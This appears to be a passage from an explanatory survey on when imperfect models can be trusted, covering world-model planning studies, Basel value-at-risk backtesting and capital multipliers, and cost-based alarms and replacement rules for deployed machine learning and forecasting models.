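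Prediction error is harder to interpret when the model works from camera images. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) world model predicts a compact numerical summary of the next image instead of the image itself. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training a released JEPA model and tested its planning after each pass through the data. One task was Push-T, a simulation in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position.

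The first pass cut the one-step prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more passes kept reducing the error in all three training runs, but success ended at 94.7%. Across the 15 models saved from the first pass onwards, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Planning still had room to improve, since success when the block started in an area with little training data rose from 80% to 89% after the first pass and finished at 88%.

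In a second task, moving between two rooms, prediction error fell by 93% and the success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points, a change well within chance variation. Cheung and He could have missed small improvements, because planning scores are very noisy. In a third task, for example, the unmodified model scored anywhere from 58% to 84% depending on the random seed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models*, found a similar mismatch in individual decisions. They studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely, in this case with 4 bits each instead of 32. Using 200 fixed sets of candidate actions, they compared two stages of a method for repairing the damage quantization does. On average, the later stage cut prediction error by 34% and selection regret (how much worse the chosen action was than the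 best in the set) by 57%. But regret rose in 19 of the sets, and prediction error fell in 16 of those.

Since the average error fell by a third, it probably fell in most of the other sets too. The 16 cases therefore show that better predictions don't guarantee a better choice, but they aren't evidence that better predictions cause worse choices. Li and colleagues also scored every action with the original 32-bit model instead of carrying it out, so their regret measures how far the chosen action scores below that model's top-scoring action, and the model's scores may be wrong.

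The same amount of noise could harm planning more or less depending on where it entered the model. When Li and colleagues added noise resembling quantization errors to one model's encoder, which summarizes the current image and the goal, planning success fell from 85.0% to 52.7%. When they added noise to the same model's predictions of the future instead, success was 84.7%. The planner uses the encoder's summaries to judge every candidate plan, so a distorted summary can affect every comparison.

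### The part of the error that changes the choice

Suppose three action sequences have true costs of 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 11, 12 and 13 has an average squared error of 100, but the planner still picks the best sequence. A model that predicts 2.1, 1.9 and 3 has an average squared error of only 0.4, and the planner picks the second best. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, separate the two kinds of error. Adding the same amount to every predicted cost, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes the planner's choice. Lu and colleagues apply whichever adjustment of this kind brings the predictions closest to the truth, and call the largest remaining error the decision-relevant residual:

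DRR = min over a > 0 and b of ( max over k of | a·ĉ_k + b − c_k | )

Here ĉ_k is the predicted cost of candidate k and c_k is its true cost. The true cost of the chosen candidate is at most 2 × DRR above the lowest available, because the adjustment doesn't change which candidate has the lowest predicted cost. The chosen candidate's true cost can exceed its adjusted prediction by at most one DRR, and the best candidate's adjusted prediction can exceed its true cost by at most one DRR. In the example, the DRR is zero for the first model and at least 0.5 for the second.

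To test the idea, Lu and colleagues further trained six model-task pairings with each of three methods, for 18 cases in all. They ran all 128 candidate sequences from each starting position in the simulator to learn their true costs. Prediction error fell in every case, but choices improved by very different amounts. The improvement had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the fall in the residual, which they based on average rather than maximum error, and 0.61 with the fall in squared error. In two of the cases, prediction error fell by 23%. In one of these, the residual fell by 19% and training closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and those the planner would make if it knew the true outcomes. In the other, the residual fell by 3% and training closed 8% of the gap.

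An agent outside a simulator can't try every candidate from the same starting point, so it can't compute its residual when it has to decide whether to defer. Also, the cost is a distance to the goal in the model's internal representation, and that distance may differ from the loss people care about.

Lu and colleagues suggest reducing the residual by having three separately trained versions of a model score each candidate. Their method, decision-aligned selection, puts the three sets of scores on a common scale, averages them and adds a penalty where the scores differ. It chose better candidates than a single version did in 12 of the 18 cases. In Push-T it raised planning success from 89.6% to 92.0%, though the average gain over nine planned comparisons was only half a percentage point.

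Averaging the versions can't remove errors they share. Versions trained by the same method shared at least 72% of their error on the best candidates. An agent that deferred only when its models disagreed could therefore miss much of their error, including any error caused by gaps in their shared training data.

All four studies from autumn 2026 find that average prediction error is a poor guide to planning once a model is reasonably accurate. None finds it worthless, since the first round of extra training helped Cheung and He's planner and squared error had some predictive value in Lu and colleagues' tests. But the evidence comes from small simulated environments, apart from a minor test on recorded robot movements. Three of the studies used Push-T and the same small JEPA model, LeWorldModel, so they are not fully independent. None of the simulations includes a loss much larger than the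 reward for success, so the studies provide little evidence about errors that could cause a rare disaster.

### When the goal changes

An error that doesn't affect the current task is safe to ignore only while the task stays the same. Suppose the robot's dock starts to supply power only when the lamp is on. If the robot sets out while the lamp is on and arrives one step later, it has a 10% chance of finding the lamp on. If it waits until the lamp is off before setting out, the chance is 90%. The model predicts a 50% chance in both cases, so the robot sees no reason to wait.

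Wang and colleagues made a change like this in their grid, so that colour, which had been irrelevant, determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. The success rate of a model with noisy colour predictions fell from 97% to 82%, and most of its failures after the change ended in the hazard. Another model, with noise on a feature that was still irrelevant, stayed at 97% even though its total error was slightly higher.

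A new goal can also expose errors that no test on the old data would find. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on expert demonstrations of Push-T and then tested them on Avoid-T, where the agent must avoid the block. The physics is the same, and every position and every movement occurs in the demonstrations. But an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next image well without using the action. Such a model may still predict an approach when the agent plans to move away.

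Nam and colleagues built eight such variants of four common tasks and found failures across several types of world model. Models that received the true positions instead of images also got worse, so errors in interpreting images can't be the whole explanation. An agent that checked its model only against the demonstrations would have found nothing wrong.

The agent can cause a similar shift by learning, because as its policy improves, it reaches new states and considers new actions. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a model that stopped learning early gradually became less accurate and worse at ranking actions. Late in training, its agreement score on the comparisons that should have been clearest was 53% to 64%, compared with 88% to 93% for a model that kept learning. A model that passed a check for one policy needs checking again when the policy changes.

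*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) examines how many goals it takes before the values of actions determine the model completely, so that every error in the model matters. In a maze with a single goal, a square's value depends only on its distance from the goal, so an action has the same value whichever of two equally distant squares it leads to. More goals remove such ambiguities. The paper's guarantee for a finite world requires at least as many goals as states if actions have random outcomes, but one goal with sufficiently varied rewards can be enough if outcomes are certain.

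An agent that must be ready for any goal therefore can't dismiss any error as irrelevant. In practice, though, a model that works for a few goals may also work for others. Letcher and colleagues extracted the world model implicit in an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to various positions. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching target speeds, a task the agent had never practised. This is encouraging, but the agent couldn't have known beforehand that its model would work for the new task.

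### The right average and the wrong risk

Even with a fixed task, a model can be good enough for an agent that cares about average reward and useless for one that wants to avoid large losses. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one state and two actions. The first action always returns 0. The second has a total return spread evenly between −2 and 2, but the model predicts exactly 0 for both. Every policy has an average return of 0 in both the model and the real environment, so the model is proper value equivalent. An agent that judges actions by the worst tenth of outcomes should avoid the second action, whose average over that tenth is −1.8, but if it relied on the model it would be indifferent between the two actions.

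Much larger losses can disappear in the same way. Suppose an action gains 200 but has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 1,000,000, for an average gain of 100. A model that replaces this gamble with a certain gain of 100 predicts the average exactly, but an agent relying on the model would take the action even if it could not survive the loss.

Kastner and colleagues prove that proper value equivalence guarantees good planning only for agents whose preferences depend on the average return alone. The possible shortfall in plan quality grows as the agent becomes more averse to risk. They propose requiring the model to match each policy's whole distribution of returns, which is enough for any attitude to risk. Learning a full distribution exactly is impractical, so they also offer a version that matches only statistics the designer chooses before training. For an agent that penalizes variance,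 these could be the average of the returns and the average of their squares. The guarantee then covers only the attitudes to risk that the chosen statistics can express.

### What an agent must know before it limits its checks

Before an agent can safely ignore part of its model, someone has to know which goals it will pursue, which policies it will compare, and whether it optimizes for the average outcome or the worst ones. How the planner uses the predictions also matters. Wang and colleagues found that the same noise on relevant features did more damage when the planner looked further ahead, so a model that passes a check for short plans may be inadequate for long ones.

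Grimm and colleagues propose using the agent's own limits to help determine in advance which policies and functions are relevant. If an agent can represent only certain policies and value functions, then a model that is equivalent for those is as good for that agent as the true one. For example, an agent that groups states into clusters needs only the right probabilities of moving between clusters. A designer can identify these limits from the agent's software without predicting its future tasks. But the agent can still be unsafe, because if a cluster contains both safe and dangerous states, the agent can't distinguish them even with a perfect model.

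When nobody can list the future goals, the agent can still act on a model that has failed a check irrelevant to its current task, as long as it records the failure. The robot could note that its lamp probabilities are wrong and keep taking the detour. If it is later given a task that involves the lamp, it should defer until it has corrected the probabilities. It should also defer if the new task depends on a feature it has never tested, because success at the old task is no evidence that the model is right about that feature.

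## Bank risk models: penalties that grow with the number of failures

Large banks use their own models to estimate how much they could lose on trading, and regulators use those estimates to set how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders bear any. Accepting any model would encourage banks to understate their risks, but regulators would soon run out of models if they banned each one at its first failure. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for bank regulators worldwide, adopted a test whose penalty grows with the number of failures.

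### Counting the days when losses exceed the forecast

Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a given period. The Basel test uses a one-day VaR at the 99% level, so a bank with a VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) calls any day with a larger loss an exception. Every quarter, the bank's supervisor counts the exceptions over the latest 12 months, or about 250 trading days, in which a correct model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

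The test checks only large losses, because the capital is there to cover them. A model can be wrong about ordinary days, or overstate every loss, without causing an exception.

Banks can measure the day's result in two ways. The actual result includes trades made during the day, which the forecast could not account for. The hypothetical result is what the bank would have gained or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The Basel Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, requires both and uses whichever gives more exceptions. A day with a missing result or forecast also counts as an exception.

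### Two kinds of error and three zones

If each day independently has a probability p of being an exception, the binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days:

P(k) = C(250, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(250 − k)

A correct model has a 1% chance of an exception each day. The probabilities of zero to four exceptions are then 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%, so the model has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time. If the VaR covers only 98% of days, the daily chance of an exception is 2% and the chance of four or fewer exceptions is 43.9%.

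A supervisor who rejected models at five or more exceptions would therefore reject about one in nine correct models and accept nearly half of models with 98% coverage. Raising the cutoff to seven would reject only 1.4% of correct models but accept 76.4% of models with 98% coverage. The Committee concluded that no single cutoff keeps both errors low, so it divided the counts into three zones: green for zero to four exceptions, yellow (now called amber) for five to nine, and red for ten or more.

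| Days the VaR really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model almost never reaches the red zone, so the Committee presumes that a model with ten exceptions is faulty. A count in the yellow zone could come from a good model or a bad one, so the bank's capital requirement will normally go up unless the bank shows that its model is sound.

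The supervisor's response also depends on the cause of the failures. If the bank's systems misrecorded an overseas office's positions, the penalty should apply, and the supervisor may ban the model if the problem is severe. If markets were unexpectedly volatile, the model may not need redesigning.

### What a short window does

A year of data gives the test little power. With 1,000 days instead of 250, the yellow zone would start at 15 exceptions under the Committee's rule. The false-alarm rate would be about 8%, and a model with 98% coverage would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But the supervisor would judge the model partly on its performance four years earlier, when the bank may have held different positions or used an older version of the model. The Committee says it had to weigh the number of observations against the need to test regularly.

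A fixed window also keeps tiny errors from causing constant alarms. A model that covers 98.9% of days instead of 99% leaves the green zone about 14% of the time, compared with 11% for a correct model, and neither rate changes from year to year.

### A penalty about the size of the error

Under the 1996 rules, a bank multiplies its VaR by at least 3 to get its capital requirement, and the multiplier increases with the number of exceptions. The Committee chose increases that should roughly restore 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If losses follow a normal curve, the 99% VaR is about 1.133 times the 98% VaR, so restoring 99% coverage takes a multiplier of 3 × 1.133, or about 3.40. The fourth column below shows the same calculation for the other counts.

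| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Implied by a normal curve | Multiplier in the current standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 3.53 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 3.88 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 3.99 (for 10) | 2.00 |

Extreme losses are more common in real markets than under a normal curve, and the Committee says this concern influenced its choice of increases. But the increases match those implied by a normal curve almost exactly, so any allowance for extreme losses has to come from the basic multiplier of 3.

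The penalty works better than the test's low power suggests because it grows with the number of exceptions. If losses are normally distributed and exceptions are independent, the average penalty for a bank with a correct model is 1.7% of its capital requirement. With 98% coverage, the average penalty is about 11%, compared with the 13% needed to correct the error. With 97% coverage, it is 21%, compared with the 24% needed. Supervisors often misjudge a model in any one year, but the mistakes are small and the average penalty is nearly right.

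The multiplier can't deter gross understatement of risk, because it is capped at 4. A bank whose VaR covered only 90% of days would receive the maximum penalty nearly every year and still hold over a quarter less capital than it would with a correct model. Supervisors therefore also need the power to ban a model.

### The rules now in force

The current Basel standard took effect in January 2023, although each country has to write it into its own rules. Its multipliers are about half the old ones because they apply to a different measure, expected shortfall. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* defines expected shortfall as the average of all losses beyond the VaR. The backtest still counts VaR exceptions.

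The standard also requires a test of each trading desk, a group of traders with a common strategy. A desk with more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR, has to use the regulators' standard formula instead of the bank's model. This is a form of deferral that affects only the desk that failed. But the limit of 12 is lenient, because a desk whose 99% VaR really covers only 95% of days will stay within it about half the time.

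A separate test checks whether the risk model leaves out anything important by comparing the daily gains and losses the model calculates with the desk's hypothetical results over 250 days. One of the test's two measures is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap. A gap below 0.09 is acceptable, and a desk with a gap above 0.12 must use the standard formula. With 250 days, these gaps correspond to p-values of 0.264 and 0.055. With 2,500 days, a gap of 0.09 would have a p-value of about three in a billion, so a 5% test would reject a desk at the edge of the acceptable range. The standard sets its limits as distances, which specify how much error is acceptable.

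A desk that fails can use the bank's model again only once this comparison is back in its green zone and the desk has stayed within the limits on exceptions for the past 12 months.

The United States has yet to finalize its version. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal that would make a standard formula the default and let banks use internal models only with approval for each trading desk. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to finalize the rules that month.

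### Size and clustering

If two banks each have a VaR of $10 million, one that loses $11 million on each of five days moves into the yellow zone, while one that loses $200 million on a single day stays in the green. A bank would also stay in the green in the ruinous example, where the disaster's probability is put at one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, because a 99% VaR leaves out losses that rare and the disaster would count as one exception.

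The Basel Committee tells supervisors to worry more about losses far above the VaR, but the capital multiplier doesn't depend on the size of the losses. Basing capital on expected shortfall helps only if the model predicts extreme losses correctly, and the number of exceptions is poor evidence of that.

Exceptions also tend to come in clusters, so the binomial error rates can be far too low. Suppose a model's long-run frequency of exceptions is correct, but they come in groups of five, with one group every two years on average. The bank would then leave the green zone in about 39% of years instead of 11%, and reach the red zone in 9% instead of 0.03%.

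Such a model is still faulty, since a good one would raise its VaR as soon as markets became volatile. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) used data from individual trading desks and found that exceptions in the previous ten business days helped predict new ones, especially during the crisis. The Basel test counts five exceptions in one week the same as five spread over a year, but the Committee lets supervisors treat exceptions with a common cause differently.

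### Do poor models pass, and do banks overstate their risk?

The Committee admits that the test has limited power, but prefers an imperfect rule to relying entirely on supervisors' judgement. Repeating the test catches more inaccurate models, but also flags more correct ones. A model with 98% coverage has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone in one year. Over three separate years, the chance of staying there every time is only about 8%. A correct model has a 29% chance of leaving the green zone in at least one of those three years.

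Banks can also avoid exceptions by reporting a higher VaR than they believe is accurate. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found that large banks' VaRs were too high both before and after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (2021), Abboud, Anderson and colleagues at the Federal Reserve explain that understating VaR costs a bank more than overstating it.

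The multiplier alone doesn't seem to explain this. Suppose a bank with a correct model raised its VaR by 11%. If losses are normally distributed, the VaR would then cover 99.5% of days, and the chance of a penalty would fall from 10.8% to 0.9%. But the bank's basic capital requirement would also rise by 11%, whereas penalties would have added only 1.7% on average. Banks may be more worried about an investigation or losing permission to use the model.

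An overstated VaR is safe in terms of capital, but it makes the backtest less informative. If a bank's VaR is normally far too high, its model can get much worse before exceptions appear.

### The 2008 crisis and March 2020

O'Brien and Szerszeń found that exceptions were too frequent and came in clusters during the 2008 crisis. They also found that a simple GARCH model, which updates its volatility forecast after each day's result, often outperformed the banks' own models. So years of high VaRs and few exceptions were poor evidence of how the banks' models would perform in a crisis.

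The next big test came in March 2020, when COVID-19 caused markets to crash. Abboud and colleagues counted 57 exceptions at nine of the largest US banks in the first quarter, or 6.3 per bank, compared with about 0.6 if the models had been correct. The VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, rose by 24.9 points in one day, whereas 99% of its daily moves in 2007–2009 were below 7.0.

To find out whether the models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues ran several standard ones on a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best GARCH models had six exceptions. A model based on the past year's returns had nine. A GARCH model with its settings fixed in 2019 also had nine, and it had 11 when it used week-old data as well. They concluded that unusual markets caused most of the banks' exceptions, but acknowledged that the banks may have had fewer exceptions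 because their VaRs were already high. Since prompt updating made such a difference in the simple portfolio, models that were slow to update may also have caused some of the banks' exceptions.

The penalties would have raised US banks' capital requirements by about $3.3 billion, or 9% of their total capital for market risk. Regulators feared that banks would respond by lending and trading less and worsen the downturn. The regulators first let banks keep their multipliers from the end of 2019, and later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March. They still counted exceptions outside these dates, which mostly had causes such as month-end valuation adjustments or risks specific to one bank.

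Other regulators also stepped in:

- The UK let banks offset the penalty against a separate requirement for risks that VaR leaves out. In an example from the Bank of England's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), ten exceptions raise the VaR-based requirement from 1,000 to 1,333.3, and the separate requirement falls from 400 to 66.7, so the total stays at 1,400.
- Switzerland froze the multiplier from February to July, according to ISDA, a trade association for the derivatives industry.
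- The ECB (2020) temporarily lowered a different multiplier, which supervisors set for each bank. ISDA welcomed this but objected that it had no direct link to the number of exceptions.

Whether this relief was justified depends on what the penalty is for, and the Committee wanted the multiplier to serve two purposes. One was to make banks improve their models, and for that it makes little sense to punish a bank for failures that the best available model would also have had. The other was to ensure that banks can absorb their losses, which they must do whether or not anyone could have predicted them.

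The exceptions in March 2020 coincided with little actual damage. They were based on hypothetical results, which leave out new trades made during the day, and the largest banks earned more from those trades than they lost on existing positions. In 2008, by contrast, trading had dried up and banks suffered large losses. Similar runs of exceptions can therefore have very different consequences, and supervisors need information from outside the test to distinguish between them.

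The Committee had anticipated such a case in 1996, when it wrote that a sudden change in markets could produce many exceptions with a single cause. It wanted supervisors to waive the red-zone penalty only in the most extraordinary circumstances, and the current standard also allows exemptions. In 2020 regulators decided which exceptions to ignore, after asking the banks for data on what had caused them. An agent that tests its own model should likewise let its mentor decide which failures to ignore, because the agent could otherwise blame every failure on unusual conditions.

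## Models in service: alarms and replacement rules set by cost

A company that deploys a machine learning model faces much the same problem as a bank supervisor. The data gradually stop resembling the model's training data, which can make its predictions worse, but retraining the model or putting a person in charge costs money. Two recent designs weigh this trade-off when deciding whether to intervene. One raises an alarm only when the model's average loss has risen by more than a chosen amount. The other replaces a model only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of replacing it.

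### An alarm for harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm that ignores changes in the data unless they make the model perform worse. It chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε_tol

R_S is the model's average loss on the kind of data it was built for, and R_T is its average loss in service. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, these averages are error rates. The tolerance, ε_tol, is also an amount of loss, so the model's owner can relate it to money or injuries. Particle physicists instead set a tolerance on the distance between two distributions.

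One of Podkopaev and Ramdas's examples shows why some changes should raise no alarm. A classifier sorts points into two well-separated groups, and the larger group's share then falls from 70% to 30%. A fit test would usually detect this change from 20 labelled points. But the error rate of the best classifier for the original mix rises only from about 2% to about 3%, so retraining would achieve little.

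The alarm works as follows:

1. Before the model goes into service, compute an upper confidence bound on its original loss from a labelled sample.
2. After each new labelled case, compute a lower confidence bound on its average loss in service. This bound has to hold at every moment at once, so that checking it repeatedly does not add false alarms.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

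If H₀ is true, an alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong. Each bound has a 2.5% chance of error, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the model runs. This guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change, but the cases must be independent and the loss must have a known maximum.

### Which changes set it off

In one simulation, the two groups overlap, and the classifier is the best possible one when group 1 makes up 25% of cases. Its error rate is then about 12.7%. If the error rate can rise by five percentage points before a change counts as harmful, group 1's share can grow to about 44%. A fall in the share to 10% would lower the error rate to 8.7%.

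Podkopaev and Ramdas used this setting to examine an existing method that tests for any change in the data. They ran it 50 times while group 1's share rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which they count as benign, and 50 times while it rose from 50% to 85%, which is harmful. The method behaved similarly in both cases. It also failed to detect a harmful change already present when monitoring began, because the data did not change after that.

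They also tried their own alarm on a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the distortions they applied to the images, only moving the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, though a person would arguably find it the mildest. In a second test, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the loss was the share of sets that omitted the correct label. With a tolerance of five points, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. Someone judging the distortions by eye could easily have intervened in the wrong cases.

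If the data keep changing, the alarm tracks the average loss since the model went into service, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions with a 10% error rate, which then jumps to 25%. If the alarm tolerates a rise of five percentage points, the overall average does not reach the 15% limit until another 5,000 decisions later.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, avoid this by computing two confidence ranges for the loss, one forwards from the start of the record and one backwards from the latest observation. They declare a change when the two ranges do not overlap. The expected delay no longer grows with the length of the good record, but the method will eventually raise false alarms. If each range has a 0.1% chance of error, the guaranteed average wait before a false alarm is only about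 500 observations.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

Both methods require knowing whether the model's predictions were right, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) therefore train a second model to estimate the first one's error on each case. They use labelled data to choose a cutoff above which the estimated error usually means a large true error. In service, they track the share of cases above the cutoff and subtract the share of false flags they found in the labelled data.

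This replaces the labels with an assumption that false flags are no more common in service than in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held only about half the time, though the violations were mostly small, often below one percentage point.

On artificial changes to four datasets, the method caught 83% of the changes that the same test would have caught with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data, with a model trained on one state and applied to other states and years, 2% of the alarms were false, but the method caught only 48% of harmful changes. The second model uses only the inputs, so if the same kind of borrower starts to default more often, the share of flagged cases stays the same and no alarm goes off.

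A few labels remove the need for that assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to guess the missing labels, then uses a small labelled sample to correct for that model's mistakes. Suppose the guessed labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases and 10% on the labelled cases, where the true rate is 20%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (20% − 10%) = 22%. This estimate is right on average even if the guesses are poor, although poor guesses make it noisier. The labelled cases must be a random sample, and a lender that learns outcomes only for the loans it approves does not have one.

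Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model answering questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average loss crossed the limit at step 280. Their alarm came at about step 500, a modest improvement on step 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used the labelled answers alone. By the time of their alarm, the model had given about 3,500 answers since the loss crossed the limit. In a test on images, a method that used no labels in service never raised an alarm during the period studied.

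### Katz's rule for replacing a model

Someone still has to choose the tolerance on loss. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) uses costs to determine when to intervene. A business that forecasts thousands of sales figures can update a model's parameters every month at little expense. Changing the model's form, for example by adding a trend or a seasonal pattern, takes more computing and staff time and can make the forecasts less stable.

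Katz's general rule is to change the form when the total loss this is expected to avoid exceeds its cost. To simplify it, suppose the current form is either good enough, in which case changing it saves nothing, or actionably wrong, in which case it causes an avoidable loss in every period. The expected saving is then the probability of the second case times the number of periods times the loss per period, so the rule is to intervene if

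q × K × c_B > c_R

- q is the probability that the current form is actionably wrong.
- K is the number of future decision periods over which the error would go on causing losses.
- c_B is the average loss per period that the intervention would avoid if the form is actionably wrong.
- c_R is the cost of the intervention, including computing, staff time, validation and any disruption.

The avoidable loss c_B depends on what the intervention achieves. If the replacement model is often no better than the old one, c_B is small even when the old model is bad.

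### Improbable or actionably wrong

A model can be almost certainly false and still have a low q. Suppose an analyst compares several forms by Bayes' rule, and the one in use has a probability of 5%. Forms that give practically the same forecasts have a combined probability of 92%, and forms that would change the forecasts enough to justify switching have 3%, so the current form is 95% likely to be wrong but only 3% likely to be actionably wrong.

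If p is the probability of the current form, q can be at most 1 − p, and it reaches that value only if every alternative would be worth switching to. So if (1 − p) × K × c_B is below c_R, the analyst can keep the current form without investigating further. Katz expresses the same check through "specification debt", defined as −ln p, which rises as evidence against the current form accumulates. A high debt justifies a closer look, but it does not establish that switching would be worthwhile.

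The limit q ≤ 1 − p holds only if the true model is among the candidates. An agent with a single candidate model gives it a probability of 1, so its specification debt is zero however bad that model is.

### When to call the mentor

Katz's rule was written for replacing forecasting models, but it also applies to deferral if c_R is the cost of the mentor's time. Suppose an agent has 20 decisions ahead, and a mentor can take over all of them for a total cost of 100. If an actionably wrong model causes an avoidable loss of 50 per decision, the loss at stake is 1,000, and the agent should defer once q exceeds 100/1,000 = 0.10. If the avoidable loss is 5,000 per decision, the threshold falls to 0.001.

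The thresholds also depend on how the mentor charges:

| Avoidable loss per decision | Loss at stake over 20 decisions | Defer above this q if the mentor costs 100 in total | Defer above this q if the mentor costs 100 per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.10 | Never |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

A mentor who has to be paid for every decision is not worth calling to prevent a loss of 50. If the mentor is only skilled enough to prevent half the loss, each threshold doubles.

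One can set the tolerance for Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm from the same numbers. A cost of 100 spread over 20 decisions is 5 per decision, so extra mistakes justify deferral once they add more than 5 to the average loss. That threshold is a rise in the error rate of ten percentage points if each mistake costs 50, or a tenth of a point if each costs 5,000.

Katz's rule compares intervening now with never intervening, and leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Waiting can be sensible when each mistake is informative and does little harm, but is much less attractive when the next piece of evidence could be a disaster.

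### A test on 47,982 monthly series

Katz tested several policies for changing a model's form, using 47,982 monthly series from a forecasting competition. Each policy forecast every series from 36 successive months, choosing among up to 12 forms of exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent observations more weight. Some policies searched for the best form on a fixed schedule. Another, based on a trigger, fitted all the forms every six months to the first 24 months of a 36-month window and compared their forecasts for the remaining 12. It switched to the best alternative if that form beat the current one by a set margin. It also searched again whenever a form had been in use for eight months.

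The table shows the average error of forecasts for the next three months, relative to a policy that searches every month.

| Policy | Relative error | Relative computing time | Searches per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search every month | 1.0000 | 100% | 36 |
| Search every 4 months | 1.0000 | 28% | 9 |
| Search every 8 months | 1.0006 | 17% | 5 |
| Trigger, with a search at least every 8 months | 1.0022 | 28% | 5.1 |
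| Never change the form | 1.0087 | 6% | 1 |

The trigger did slightly worse than searching every eight months and took more computing time. When Katz made it more sensitive, the error rose by up to 3.4%, because the trigger kept replacing adequate models in response to noise. Never changing the form raised the error by less than 1%, so the avoidable loss c_B was small and no trigger could have helped much.

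The trigger did better on longer forecasts. For forecasts covering the next 18 months, its error was 0.4% lower than the eight-month schedule's on the 38,134 series long enough to test. A more cautious variant used the same trigger but chose the replacement by how well each form fitted the whole window, with a penalty for extra parameters. It beat the schedule at all five forecast lengths, by less than 0.2%. At three months, changing only how the replacement was chosen turned a small loss into a small gain, which supports Katz's decision to define c_B by the intervention actually carried out.

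Katz also tested a classic warning signal that rises when a model's recent errors lean in one direction. It did as well as searching every month, but it triggered an average of about nine searches per series, and a fixed schedule of nine searches did equally well. An agent's alarm should be compared with calling the mentor equally often at fixed times, because it is useful only if it does better.

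In-sample misfit was almost useless for deciding when to act. Katz estimated each model form's specification debt from its fit to the data used for fitting, then checked whether higher debt predicted worse forecasts. In simulations where the process changed and the model's form stayed fixed, the average correlation between debt and later forecast error was 0.03. The gap between the current form and the best alternative on held-out data had a correlation of 0.34 with later error. With only 36 months of data, the best-fitting form has often fitted noise, so a good model can have a high debt. The held-out gap also predicted later error in a noisy series where nothing had changed, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that the process has changed.

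In other simulations, the best response depended on the cause of the bad forecasts. After a sudden and lasting change in level, searching every month worked best because the triggers reacted too slowly. When 3% of the observations were outliers, a policy that rarely changed the form had an error 11% lower than searching every month, because searching on corrupted data tends to select a bad form. A mentor who can find out whether a jump in the data is a real change or a recording error may therefore help more than a better trigger.

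The experiment only partly tests the rule. Katz compared triggers at different settings but did not estimate q or compare the expected saving with a real cost of intervening. The settings also came from the same data as the results. The held-out gap predicts how badly the current model will do, not how much a replacement would help.

### Where the probability comes from

The rule is less reliable when q is inaccurate. If all the candidates may be wrong, Katz suggests replacing their probabilities with an estimate calibrated on past performance, such as how often similar warning signs preceded avoidable losses.

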